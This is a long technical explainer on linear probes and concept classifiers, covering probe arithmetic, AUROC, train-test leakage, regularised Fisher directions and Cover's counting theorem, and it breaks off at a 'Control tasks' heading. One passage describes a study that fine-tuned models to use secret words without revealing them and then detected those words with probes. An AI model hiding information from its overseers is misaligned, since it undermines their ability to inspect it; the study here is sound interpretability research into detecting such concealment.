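# Linear Probes and Concept Classifiers: Testing Whether a Model Separates Semantic Categories, and Allowing for Classifier Error

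## Activations, linear probes and what it means to separate two categories

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network, to test whether those numbers can be used to distinguish inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it. The property, usually called a concept, might be positive sentiment in a review or a horse in a photograph. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Other classifiers work on a model's outputs, for instance by labelling the pictures that an image generator produces, and the term "concept classifier" covers both kinds. Both make mistakes, and much of the literature is about telling those mistakes apart from facts about the model.

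### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation, and its numbers are unlabeled. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate activation for every token at every layer. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations 4,096 numbers long, so it produces 320 activations for a ten-token sentence.

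In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these activations are in what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream is a running sum that starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. The stream does no computing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The sum is a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

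Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream space, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as number 1,207, to represent "horse". A tool that looks for concepts in the residual stream should be able to weigh all the coordinates together.

### From an activation to a score

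A linear probe does this in the simplest way available. Write h for the activation. The probe has one weight for each number in h, which together make up a vector w, and one extra constant b. Its score is

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The probe outputs "present" if the score is above zero and "absent" otherwise. Many implementations first convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and set the threshold at 0.5. This gives the same decisions because the sigmoid equals 0.5 exactly when the score is zero.

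Suppose each activation had only two numbers, so that we could plot each review as a dot on a graph, blue for praise and red for complaint. If a straight line can separate all the blue dots from all the red ones, the two categories are linearly separable. The vector w is an arrow at right angles to that line, pointing toward the blue side, and b fixes where the line sits. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a dot at (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and counts as praise, while a dot at (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and counts as complaint. The further a dot lies from the line, the further its score is from zero. With 4,096 numbers, the line becomes a flat surface in 4,096-dimensional space, but the arithmetic is the same. People call w a concept direction.

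Now suppose the red dots form a clump in the middle of the page and the blue dots form a ring around them. The categories are easy to tell apart by eye, but no straight line separates them. A linear probe would fail here even though the information is present, because it tests only whether the categories lie on two sides of a flat boundary.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrated the difference between containing information and presenting it in a usable form. They printed a photograph of a lion beside its image file, written as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone in the savannah. A network's layers can rearrange information about the input but never add to it, since each layer works only from what the previous one passed on. Alain and Bengio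 fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to predict which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories a picture belonged to. The probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block, decreasing at every step but one. Linear separability in the intermediate layers is a by-product of training the final layer, which is itself a linear classifier, and the training objective does not explicitly require it.

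That paper gave the method its name. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and they blocked any training signal from the probe back into the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two earlier papers, published in 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, focused on the vector w instead of the probe's accuracy. They collected examples of a concept, such as striped textures, and trained a linear classifier to tell their activations from those of random images. They kept the vector at right angles to the boundary and named it a concept activation vector. They used it to estimate how much a small shift in the activations toward "striped"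 would raise an image network's score for "zebra". A user could define a new concept with a few dozen pictures from a search engine, without retraining the network.

### Counting the errors

A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit a few hundred training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore close to worthless, so researchers report accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used to fit the probe. In a typical case, *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 11,854 short texts in which the concept of ambition is either present or absent, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. A probe on Llama-3-8B's activation at the last token reached 81% accuracy at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. At the embedding, before any layer has run, accuracy stayed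 near 50%, as expected, because the last token's vector does not yet contain any information about the rest of the text.

Accuracy can still make a classifier look better than it is when one category is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-out texts mention a horse. A probe for "this text mentions a horse" that always answers "no" would be 90% accurate but detect none of the 100.

| | Probe's answer: horse | Probe's answer: no horse | Total |
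|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in the text | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No horse in the text | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The probe is right 890 times, so its accuracy is 89%. A rule that always answers "no horse" would score 90%. Scoring the two rows separately is more informative. The true-positive rate is the share of horse texts that the probe catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of horse-free texts that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The rule that always answers "no horse" has 0% for both. As long as the texts within each row stay similar, these two rates, unlike accuracy, do not depend on how common horse texts are in the test set. Even with a false-positive rate of only 10%, more than half of the 170 texts the probe flags have no horse in them.

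Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the probe detect more horse texts but also raise more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three horse texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two other texts score 0.5 and 0.2, the horse text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss a change in their level. If an edit to the model lowered every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but a probe with a fixed threshold might start answering "absent" for every text.

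### Classifiers that look at outputs

Image generators are usually tested on their output. Someone prompts the model for a church, and a separate classifier labels the resulting image. A common choice of classifier is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and was trained to predict which images and texts belong together. To label a picture, one supplies a list of class names and picks the most probable match. Radford and colleagues observe that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier from the class names. CLIP's labelling is therefore a weighted sum over an activation, as in a linear probe, but CLIP computes that activation from the finished picture, without using the generator's internals.

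An output classifier measures what the model produced, while a probe measures what its activations contain, and the two can disagree. Abdelwahab and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on a language model to judge another model's text, since the judge would have only the text to go on, and that text could be misleading. But if the concern is that an image generator will draw something it should not, the classifier should examine the image.

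Output classifiers have error rates too. Suppose an unedited image model is given many prompts, and a classifier detects the requested concept in 70% of its pictures. The other 30% are some mixture of pictures the model drew badly and good pictures the classifier labelled wrongly, and we can't tell the proportions from the score alone. The score doesn't mean the model has lost 30% of its concepts.

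Real scores look much like this. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, generated 500 pictures of each of ten objects with the unedited image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and labelled them with ResNet-50. The average score was 78.2%, with French horns at 99.6%, churches at 73.8% and cassette players at 15.6%. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, tested the same generator with the same kind of classifier but also accepted "tape player" as a correct label for a cassette player, and the score was 78.0%. The extra label probably explains most of the increase, so the 15.6% is weak evidence that the model could barely draw a cassette player. It may not explain all of it, because the two groups used different pictures and other objects' scores also changed (garbage trucks fell from 85.4%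 to 78.0%). Scores for unedited models also fall short of 100% with other classifiers. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, checked an unedited model's pictures with CLIP and with three models that answer yes-or-no questions about an image, and the score was about 92% with each of the four.

An edited model's score should therefore be compared with the unedited model's score on the same test. When Gandikota and colleagues erased one object at a time, the average score for the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%, a drop of 15 points. Measuring from 100% would give a drop of almost 37 points, but about 22 of those were already missing before the edit. Classifier errors also tend to make such drops look smaller than they are, so the 15 points may understate the damage.

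### Three claims that a good score seems to support

When a probe does very well on held-out examples, people draw at least three conclusions, often in the same sentence. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a classifier of this kind can predict its labels from the activations. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, lists the conditions on this claim. The activations must have features that predict the property, and a specific family of functions must be able to use those features after a specific training procedure on a specific dataset. The predictions must also be tested on held-out examples and be better than a baseline representation would allow. Without these conditions, the claim is too easy to satisfy. Hewitt remarks that nobody would credit a camera with having learned to classify images just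 because a neural network can learn to label its photographs. The conditions also apply to a low score, which shows only that this probe failed with this data. The concept may still be present, as it was in the example of the clump inside the ring.

A stronger claim is that the score follows this concept and not something that tends to accompany it. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) argues that accuracy cannot establish this. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it does not, and let N be the same for the food. Compare two scores, one equal to T and the other to T + 0.6N. Under the second, every review that praises the service scores at least 1, and every other review scores at most 0.6, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But if someone rewrites a review so that only the verdict on the food changes, the second score moves by 0.6 and the first does not change.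 The argument works for any multiple of N between 0 and 1, so a score with a perfect AUROC can still depend heavily on the food. Klein calls N a nuisance attribute. Detecting its effect requires varying the food while holding the service fixed, and an ordinary held-out test set drawn from the same reviews does not do that.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction the probe found, and nothing so far bears on it. Belinkov attributes the difficulty to the experiment's design. The probe is trained on the activations of a model that has already been trained, and the model's own task plays no part in this step. A property can therefore be present in the activations without contributing to any prediction. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy that comes close to showing this directly. They trained models on data in which some linguistic property had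 the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. A clean score doesn't help establish use either. Klein is explicit that the restaurant-style tests concern what a score tracks in the text and leave open what the model computes with it. A model could also rely on a direction that blends service with food, in which case the probe would have found something the model uses, but the label would be wrong.

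## Collecting examples and fitting the probe

All three claims depend on choices that researchers make before a probe produces any score: what counts as the concept and what counts as its absence, which examples to hold back for testing, where in the network to read the activations, and how to compute w and b. A badly made split between training and test examples can change a result by more than 20 points of accuracy, and no fitting method will correct for that.

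### Defining the concept and its absence

A concept's definition should be specific enough that two people would usually label the same text the same way. The negative examples need as much care as the positive ones, because fitting finds whatever boundary best divides the two sets. If the positives for "ambition" came from interviews with athletes and the negatives from weather reports, a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting whether a text is about people.

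Matched pairs make it harder for a probe to rely on such shortcuts. To build their ambition dataset and three others, Abdelwahab and colleagues took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books, and used them as templates. For each template, they gave a language model a definition of the concept and had it write two new texts with the same structure, one with the concept and one without. They then relabelled every text with a separate prompt, which they had refined until its labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 examples. They kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, so that sentence structure would be a poor predictor of the label.

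In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The sentences have the same structure, but the speaker's name and gender also differ. Such differences do no harm if they average out over thousands of pairs, but if the generator tended to make the ambitious speaker a man, a probe could pick up on gender. Abdelwahab and colleagues read through several pairs but did not check them systematically, and they warn that subtle patterns may remain. They also note that the training and test texts came from one model and one prompt, so accuracy on the test set may overstate how well the probe would do on text from other sources.

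Researchers can balance a nuisance attribute if they know about it. In one dataset that Klein used, of short biographies, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women, so a probe for "surgeon" can do well partly by detecting men. To prevent this, researchers can sort the examples into four cells (male surgeons, female surgeons, male nurses, female nurses) and draw equally from each. A training set of 2,000 would then have 500 per cell, whereas a strongly correlated one might have 900, 100, 100 and 900. Klein trained probes on both kinds of data and then edited only the nuisance in new texts. With balanced training, the average shift in the score was at most 8% of the gap between the two classes in three of the four settings. In the fourth, where the concept was praise for a restaurant's service and the nuisance was praise for its food, the shift still reached 28% for one model.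 Balancing also requires labels for the nuisance, so it can't correct for attributes that researchers haven't identified.

### Keeping related examples on one side of the split

Researchers usually divide the examples into three sets. They fit the probe on the training set, use a development set to choose settings such as the layer, and use the test set once, at the end. With cross-validation, they divide the data into several parts, often five, and test on each part in turn after training on the rest. Either way, a random split can put one version of a text in the training data and another in the test data. The probe may then do well on the test data by matching the two versions.

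Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) describe this risk in their own work, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To test them, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned 20 copies of the language model Qwen3-8B, each to use one of five secret words internally without revealing it. They also trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations which word it had, or whether it was the original model with no secret. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, but the probes were more than 98% accurate at every layer tested, even when the prompt was an arithmetic question.

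Each of the 21 models contributed about 100 examples, all with the same label, and cross-validation split each model's examples between training and test sets. When the probe was tested on an example from one model, it had already trained on roughly 80 others from that model. Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways unrelated to the secret word, so a probe could learn to identify each model and output the word that goes with it. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the result may partly reflect stable signatures of the individual models. Each word had four models, so a stricter test would train on three and test on the fourth. In a related check, they trained a probe under one combination of fine-tuning recipe and prompt type and tested it under others, and they report that the trace of the word carries over across many of these conditions. This makes it less likely that the probe relies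 only on model signatures, but the 98% figure alone doesn't rule that out.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a case where leakage produced an almost perfect score. The control used two models fine-tuned on random splits of data unrelated to honesty, so an honesty probe should have had nothing to detect. The AUROC was still close to 1 because some activations were exact duplicates, and the train-test split had put copies of the same vector on both sides. Assigning each cluster of duplicates entirely to either the training or the test data removed the leak.

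When related examples are split between the training and test sets, their labels determine whether the measured accuracy is too high or too low. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested whether a probe could tell which of two replies a person had preferred. For each pair, Kirin subtracted the rejected reply's activation from the preferred one's to get a difference Δ, then entered it twice, as Δ with one label and as −Δ with the other. Since w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ), a probe with weights w and no constant term that classifies one row correctly also classifies the other correctly. A random split therefore revealed many of the test answers, because it put one row of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A second probe scored each reply on its own. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training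 set with the opposite label. The probe tended to give the test reply that label, which was wrong, so it scored far below chance. The first version of the paper presented this result as evidence about how the model stores preferences.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, ran into the same problem with questions that came in two versions, one with a passage that contradicted the model's memory and one without. Leakage can also have little effect. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted probes to the vectors for the vocabulary tokens of Pythia-160M, a small language model. In a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the training set, but keeping variants on the same side of the split lowered performance by only about three points. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested whether probes detect errors in a model's reasoning, and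 keeping all variants of a problem together made practically no difference.

| Study | What related examples shared | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin, difference between replies | Same pair, sign reversed | 84.5% accuracy | 61.5% |
| Kirin, single replies | Same conversation, opposite label | 21.75% accuracy | 54.9% |
| Yen, layer 8 | Same question, opposite label | 24.4% accuracy | 56% |
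| *Learning to Read Out* | Variants of the same word | 0.874 median balanced accuracy | 0.841 |
| *The Knowing-Saying Gap* | Same base problem | Near-perfect AUROC | Within 0.003 on all five models |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. Kirin's corrected figures also include a change in how long texts were cut.)

The fix is to split the data by whatever generated the related rows, such as the template, the source document or the model checkpoint, and then to check that none of those units appears on both sides. Sometimes an example belongs to two units. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) used pairs of words such as "body" and "leg", and divided the words between training and test, treating "leg" and "legs" as one word. It discarded any pair with one word on each side. This left less data, but otherwise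 the probe could have learned something about "leg" in training and reused it in the test.

### Choosing the layer and the token

A probe can usually be fitted at any of several dozen layers, and reporting the best test score among them tends to overstate accuracy. Suppose that the probes at all 32 layers of a model had a true accuracy of 80%, and that we tested each on 200 examples. The measured accuracies would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the best of 32 independent measurements would be almost 6 points too high on average. The real inflation is smaller because probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. Choosing the layer on development data and reporting its score on the test set avoids the problem.

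The choice of layer often makes little difference. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) probed three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) at ten depths for whether an answer was true, whether a review was positive and whether the model could answer a question correctly. For a given model and concept, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the way through the network onward, but it was clearly lower in earlier layers.

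The layer matters much more when the probe will run on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on. Yen trained probes on the question-answering data, then applied them to a model that was breaking biographies into separate claims, to detect claims where the model had used a date from memory instead of the biography's. The AUROC was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28. Accuracy on the original questions did not predict this difference between layers. It was higher at layer 20 (88%) than at layer 28 (82%), but layer 20's AUROC on the claims was only 0.63. The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some random directions scored about 0.9 on the same claims. Still, the development data should resemble the text the probe will be used on. If no such data exist, it is better to report every layer than to pick one.

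The researcher also has to choose which token's activation to read. The last token is a natural choice because only its activation can reflect the whole text. The main alternative is to average the activations of all tokens. On the short ambition texts, Abdelwahab and colleagues found that averaging did better at most layers. Even averaging the token embeddings, before any layer had run, gave 87% accuracy, so word choice carried much of the signal. Averaging did worse on 32-sentence stories in which ambition appeared in only two sentences, because it diluted those two among the rest, while the last-token probe's output rose and fell with them.

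Sadeghi and Becker also got a mixed result. Averaging lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016 and raised it for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, though the sentiment gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that sentiment is spread over a whole review. A third option, scoring every token and keeping the highest score, was worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10. But they had fitted the direction on last tokens only, so this shows that such a direction doesn't carry over to other positions. A probe fitted on all positions might do better.

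A probe can also score poorly because of errors in the text that reaches the model, so that text is worth checking. Kirin's software cut long conversations after 384 tokens, but the two members of a pair differed only in the final reply. Of 8,000 test pairs, 649 became identical inputs, nearly all because of the cut, and the scoring rule counted each of these pairs as an error. Removing tokens from the start instead and counting ties as half right together raised the accuracy by about four points. In Yen's experiments on another model, Mistral-7B, the software inserted the start-of-text marker twice, and the probe scored near chance. Fixing this changed both the selected layer and the score.

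### Two directions from the class averages

The simplest probe comes straight from the averages. Let μ₁ be the mean activation of the positive training examples and μ₀ the mean of the negative ones. The difference of class means is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀,

and using it as w gives a high score to activations that lie further toward the positive mean. It requires no tuning and no matrix algebra, and it is fairly stable with few examples. Its weakness is that it ignores how widely the examples of each class spread around their mean. A coordinate with a large difference gets a large weight even if it is very noisy.

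The Fisher discriminant corrects for the spread. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates within a class, averaged over the two classes, and its other entries record which coordinates vary together. The discriminant is

w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ_W⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. This direction maximises the variance of the score between classes relative to its variance within them. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other way of scoring the activations has a higher AUROC.

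In a two-coordinate example, the class means differ by Δμ = (1, 3), and the within-class variances are 1 and 9 with no correlation, so Σ_W = diag(1, 9). The AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. If the scores in each class are normal with standard deviation s, and the mean scores differ by g, then the difference between the two draws is normal with mean g and standard deviation √2·s. The AUROC is therefore Φ(g/(√2·s)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

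With the mean difference, w = (1, 3):

- The gap is g = 1·1 + 3·3 = 10.
- The variance of the score is 1²·1 + 3²·9 = 82, so s ≈ 9.06.
- The AUROC is Φ(10/(1.414·9.06)) = Φ(0.78) ≈ 0.78.

With the Fisher discriminant, w = (1/1, 3/9) = (1, 1/3):

- The gap is g = 1·1 + (1/3)·3 = 2.
- The variance is 1²·1 + (1/3)²·9 = 2, so s ≈ 1.41.
- The AUROC is Φ(2/(1.414·1.414)) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

Each coordinate separates the classes by one standard deviation, so they are equally informative, and either alone would give an AUROC of 0.76. The second coordinate dominates the mean difference, so using both coordinates barely improves on using one. The Fisher discriminant gives them equal influence.

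In this example, rescaling the coordinates to have equal variance would have fixed the mean difference, but that doesn't work when coordinates are correlated. Suppose the first coordinate separates the classes by one standard deviation, the second has the same mean in both, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. The mean difference gives the second coordinate no weight and stays at 0.76. The Fisher discriminant subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate, which cancels much of the noise in the first, and reaches about 0.88. So a coordinate can have a large weight even if its mean doesn't differ between the classes.

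### More dimensions than examples

With real activations, Σ_W has to be estimated, and there are rarely enough examples. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the deviations from the two class means span at most 998 dimensions, so the estimated spread is exactly zero in the other 3,098 or more. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, because computing one would mean dividing by those zeros. The zeros are also wrong, because new examples do vary in those dimensions and the training set was too small to show it.

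The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to the variance in every direction. Scaled to length one, this gives the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker studied:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w_λ points along the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the correction for spread grows, and if Σ_W has an inverse, w_λ approaches the Fisher discriminant. If it has none, w_λ approaches the part of Δμ that lies entirely in the dimensions with zero estimated spread. Along that direction, every positive training example gets the same score and so does every negative one. The training data look perfectly separated, which says little about new data.

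The scale of λ only makes sense relative to the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker measure it in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, which was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to one with the same total variance spread evenly over all dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 5:

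| λ | Direction, with first weight set to 1 | Gap between mean scores | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (1, 0.33) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| 5 (= τ) | (1, 1.29) | 4.86 | 3.98 | 0.81 |
| Very large (mean difference) | (1, 3) | 10 | 9.06 | 0.78 |

Any λ above zero is a loss here, because we know the covariance exactly. When the covariance is a poor estimate, some regularisation helps. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ along with the mean difference, and in all six combinations of model and concept the best probes were near λ = τ. They had held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Gemma had the lowest values, 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, apparently because most of its mean difference lies along directions that do not carry the concept. Someone who had tried only the mean difference on Gemma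 might have concluded that the model barely separates true answers from false ones. (Which direction best changes the model's behaviour is another matter, and there the mean difference often does better.)

Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting by keeping only the top principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Kirin's linear probe did about one point better on 512 components than on all 2,048 dimensions. Cutting much further can lose information. When Abdelwahab and colleagues kept only 80 of Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions, accuracy at layer 15 fell from 91% to 80%.

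### Logistic regression and support vector machines

The two other common methods find w by optimisation and never estimate a covariance matrix. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With labels y of +1 and −1, it minimises

the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b))) + (α/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the L2 penalty. Without the penalty, and with more dimensions than examples, the fit has no finite solution. The training examples are then usually separable, and multiplying all the weights by ten makes every correct answer more confident, so the weights keep growing. The penalty stops this. For normal classes with a shared covariance, logistic regression approaches the Fisher direction as the number of examples grows, but it doesn't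 need the classes to be normal. It also outputs probabilities, though these can be overconfident on new data. These advantages probably explain why it is the most common choice.

A linear support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. In its usual form it minimises

½‖w‖² + C × the sum of max(0, 1 − y(w·h + b)).

An example on the correct side and beyond the margin, however far out, adds nothing to the sum, so the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine the answer. The constant C sets the weight given to margin violations. The method suits data with many dimensions and few examples, but its scores aren't probabilities, and with a large C a few mislabelled examples can shift the boundary considerably. As Sadeghi and Becker note, a logistic probe on separable data tends toward the same maximum-margin direction as its regularization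 penalty approaches zero, so the two methods often give similar results.

How much the method matters depends on the task. For Klein's surgeons and nurses, 65 of 70 combinations of layer, method and settings on one model were statistically equivalent in AUROC to the best. On the restaurant reviews, Klein could establish equivalence for only 9 of 70. Logistic regression or the regularised discriminant is a reasonable default, with the penalty chosen on development data. The mean difference is a useful check, since a large gap between it and the other methods means that the spread within classes strongly affects the result.

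### Standardising, fitting and setting the threshold

Before fitting, researchers often standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation must be computed from the training set alone, or information about the test set leaks into the fitting. Standardising matters because an L2 penalty treats all weights alike. Without it, a coordinate with values near 0.01 needs a huge weight and is penalised far more than one with values in the thousands. Some studies only subtract the mean, as Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They also ran each probe with three random seeds to average out variation in the fitting.

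The optimiser that fits the probe also has to run until it converges. Optimisers work in steps and usually have a limit on the number of steps, so they can stop too early. In a draft of Kirin's paper, three of four logistic fits had reached the limit, and the results depended on how many processor threads the computer used. When the fits ran to convergence, they gave identical results with one thread and with eight.

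The probe also needs a threshold to give yes-or-no answers. Logistic regression has a default threshold at a score of zero. For the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant, a common choice is the midpoint between the two classes' mean scores. In the two-dimensional example with the Fisher direction, if the negative class has a mean score of 0, the positive class has a mean of 2 and the midpoint is 1. With a threshold of 1, the true-positive rate is 76% and the false-positive rate is 24%. If false alarms are especially harmful, we could raise the threshold to 1.81, which lowers the false-positive rate to 10% and the true-positive rate to 55%.

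A threshold meant to give a certain false-positive rate should be set using examples that the probe was not fitted on. Sadeghi and Becker used one of their probes to flag questions that a model was unlikely to answer correctly. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores for questions the model had answered correctly in a held-out part of the training data. On the training data as a whole, the same threshold fell between the 91st and 96th percentiles. A 90th-percentile threshold taken from all the training data would have been lower and caused more false alarms, which is expected if a probe separates its own training examples more cleanly than new ones.

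### How many examples are enough

Recent studies use very different amounts of data. Yen trained on 852 activations. Sadeghi and Becker estimated their directions from 1,000 reviews and from 2,944 answers, Klein trained on samples of 2,000 texts, and Bersia and Gaintseva had about 2,100 examples for each probe. The datasets of Abdelwahab and colleagues have between 8,296 and 15,350 examples, including those held out, and Kirin used 32,000 pairs. More data doesn't guarantee a higher score. Kirin's probe had the most data but reached only 61.5%, because the model's activations contain only a weak signal of human preferences, at least in a form a linear probe can use.

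None of these figures shows how the result would change with more or fewer examples. Yen's test of 20 training splits comes closest. The AUROC on the biography claims had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the layer. With a standard deviation of 0.10, two researchers who followed the same procedure on different samples could easily get 0.75 and 0.85.

A rough calculation shows how the number of examples affects a probe's accuracy. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions with equal, independent noise in each, and the class means are three standard deviations apart. The best possible probe would have an AUROC of 0.98. A probe that uses the difference in class means, estimated from 100 examples, half of them positive, would reach only about 0.69, because small errors in 4,096 coordinates add up. With 1,000 examples it would reach about 0.90, and with 10,000 about 0.97. Real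 activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the numbers for an actual model could be quite different. Still, a poor score from 100 examples is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

Related examples also provide less information than independent ones. Sadeghi and Becker used 2,944 answers to 408 questions, about seven per question, and warn that confidence intervals which treat the answers as independent are too narrow. Bersia and Gaintseva's 2,100 examples come from 21 models, so the effective sample size for testing whether a probe would recognise a secret word in a newly fine-tuned model is closer to 21 than to 2,100.

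## Checking that the separation is more than chance or surface wording

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples however they are labelled, and a counting argument gives the exact limit on how many it can fit this way. Even a good score on held-out examples may be weak evidence about the model, because the probe can get that score by detecting individual words, which anyone could count without running the model.

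### How many labellings a flat boundary can separate

Three dots on a page can be coloured red or blue in eight ways, and if the dots are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the colours every time. With four dots, no three of them on one line, a straight line can separate the colours in 14 of the 16 colourings. If the dots are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the colourings with one pair of opposite corners red and the other pair blue. With six dots, again no three on one line, a straight line can separate the colours in only half of the 64 colourings.

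Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a count that covers any number of points N in d dimensions. For a boundary with a constant term b, the number of separable labellings is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The points have to be in general position, which on a page means that no three lie on one line.

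Orhan (2014) derives the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. Any separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings with two extensions equals the count for the old points in one dimension fewer. Adding this number to the old count gives the new total, which for the fourth dot on the page is 8 + 6 = 14.

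Dividing the count by 2^N gives the share of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is at most d + 1, there are at most d tosses, so every labelling is separable. If N = 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, and getting at most d heads is exactly as likely as getting more than d, so half the labellings are separable. In 4,096 dimensions, this halfway point is 8,194 examples, and the share falls steeply around it, from about 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400.

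A linear probe can therefore separate 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions perfectly under every possible labelling. Such a fit doesn't determine how to label a new example. Adding one makes 1,001 points, still far fewer than 4,097, so some perfect boundaries put the new example on the positive side and others on the negative side. By Cover's analysis, if the labels are random, about half of all new points are still ambiguous in this way after 12,000 training examples. In practice, real categories tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between them. Both tendencies help, but Cover's analysis leaves them out. Only held-out examples can show whether they help enough in a given case.

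Real activations may not be in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that if the points lie in a smaller subspace, the theorem applies with that subspace's dimension. More generally, *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position. The extreme case is duplicate points. For example, all texts that end in a full stop have the same last-token vector at the embedding layer, so no boundary can give them different labels.

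### Control tasks

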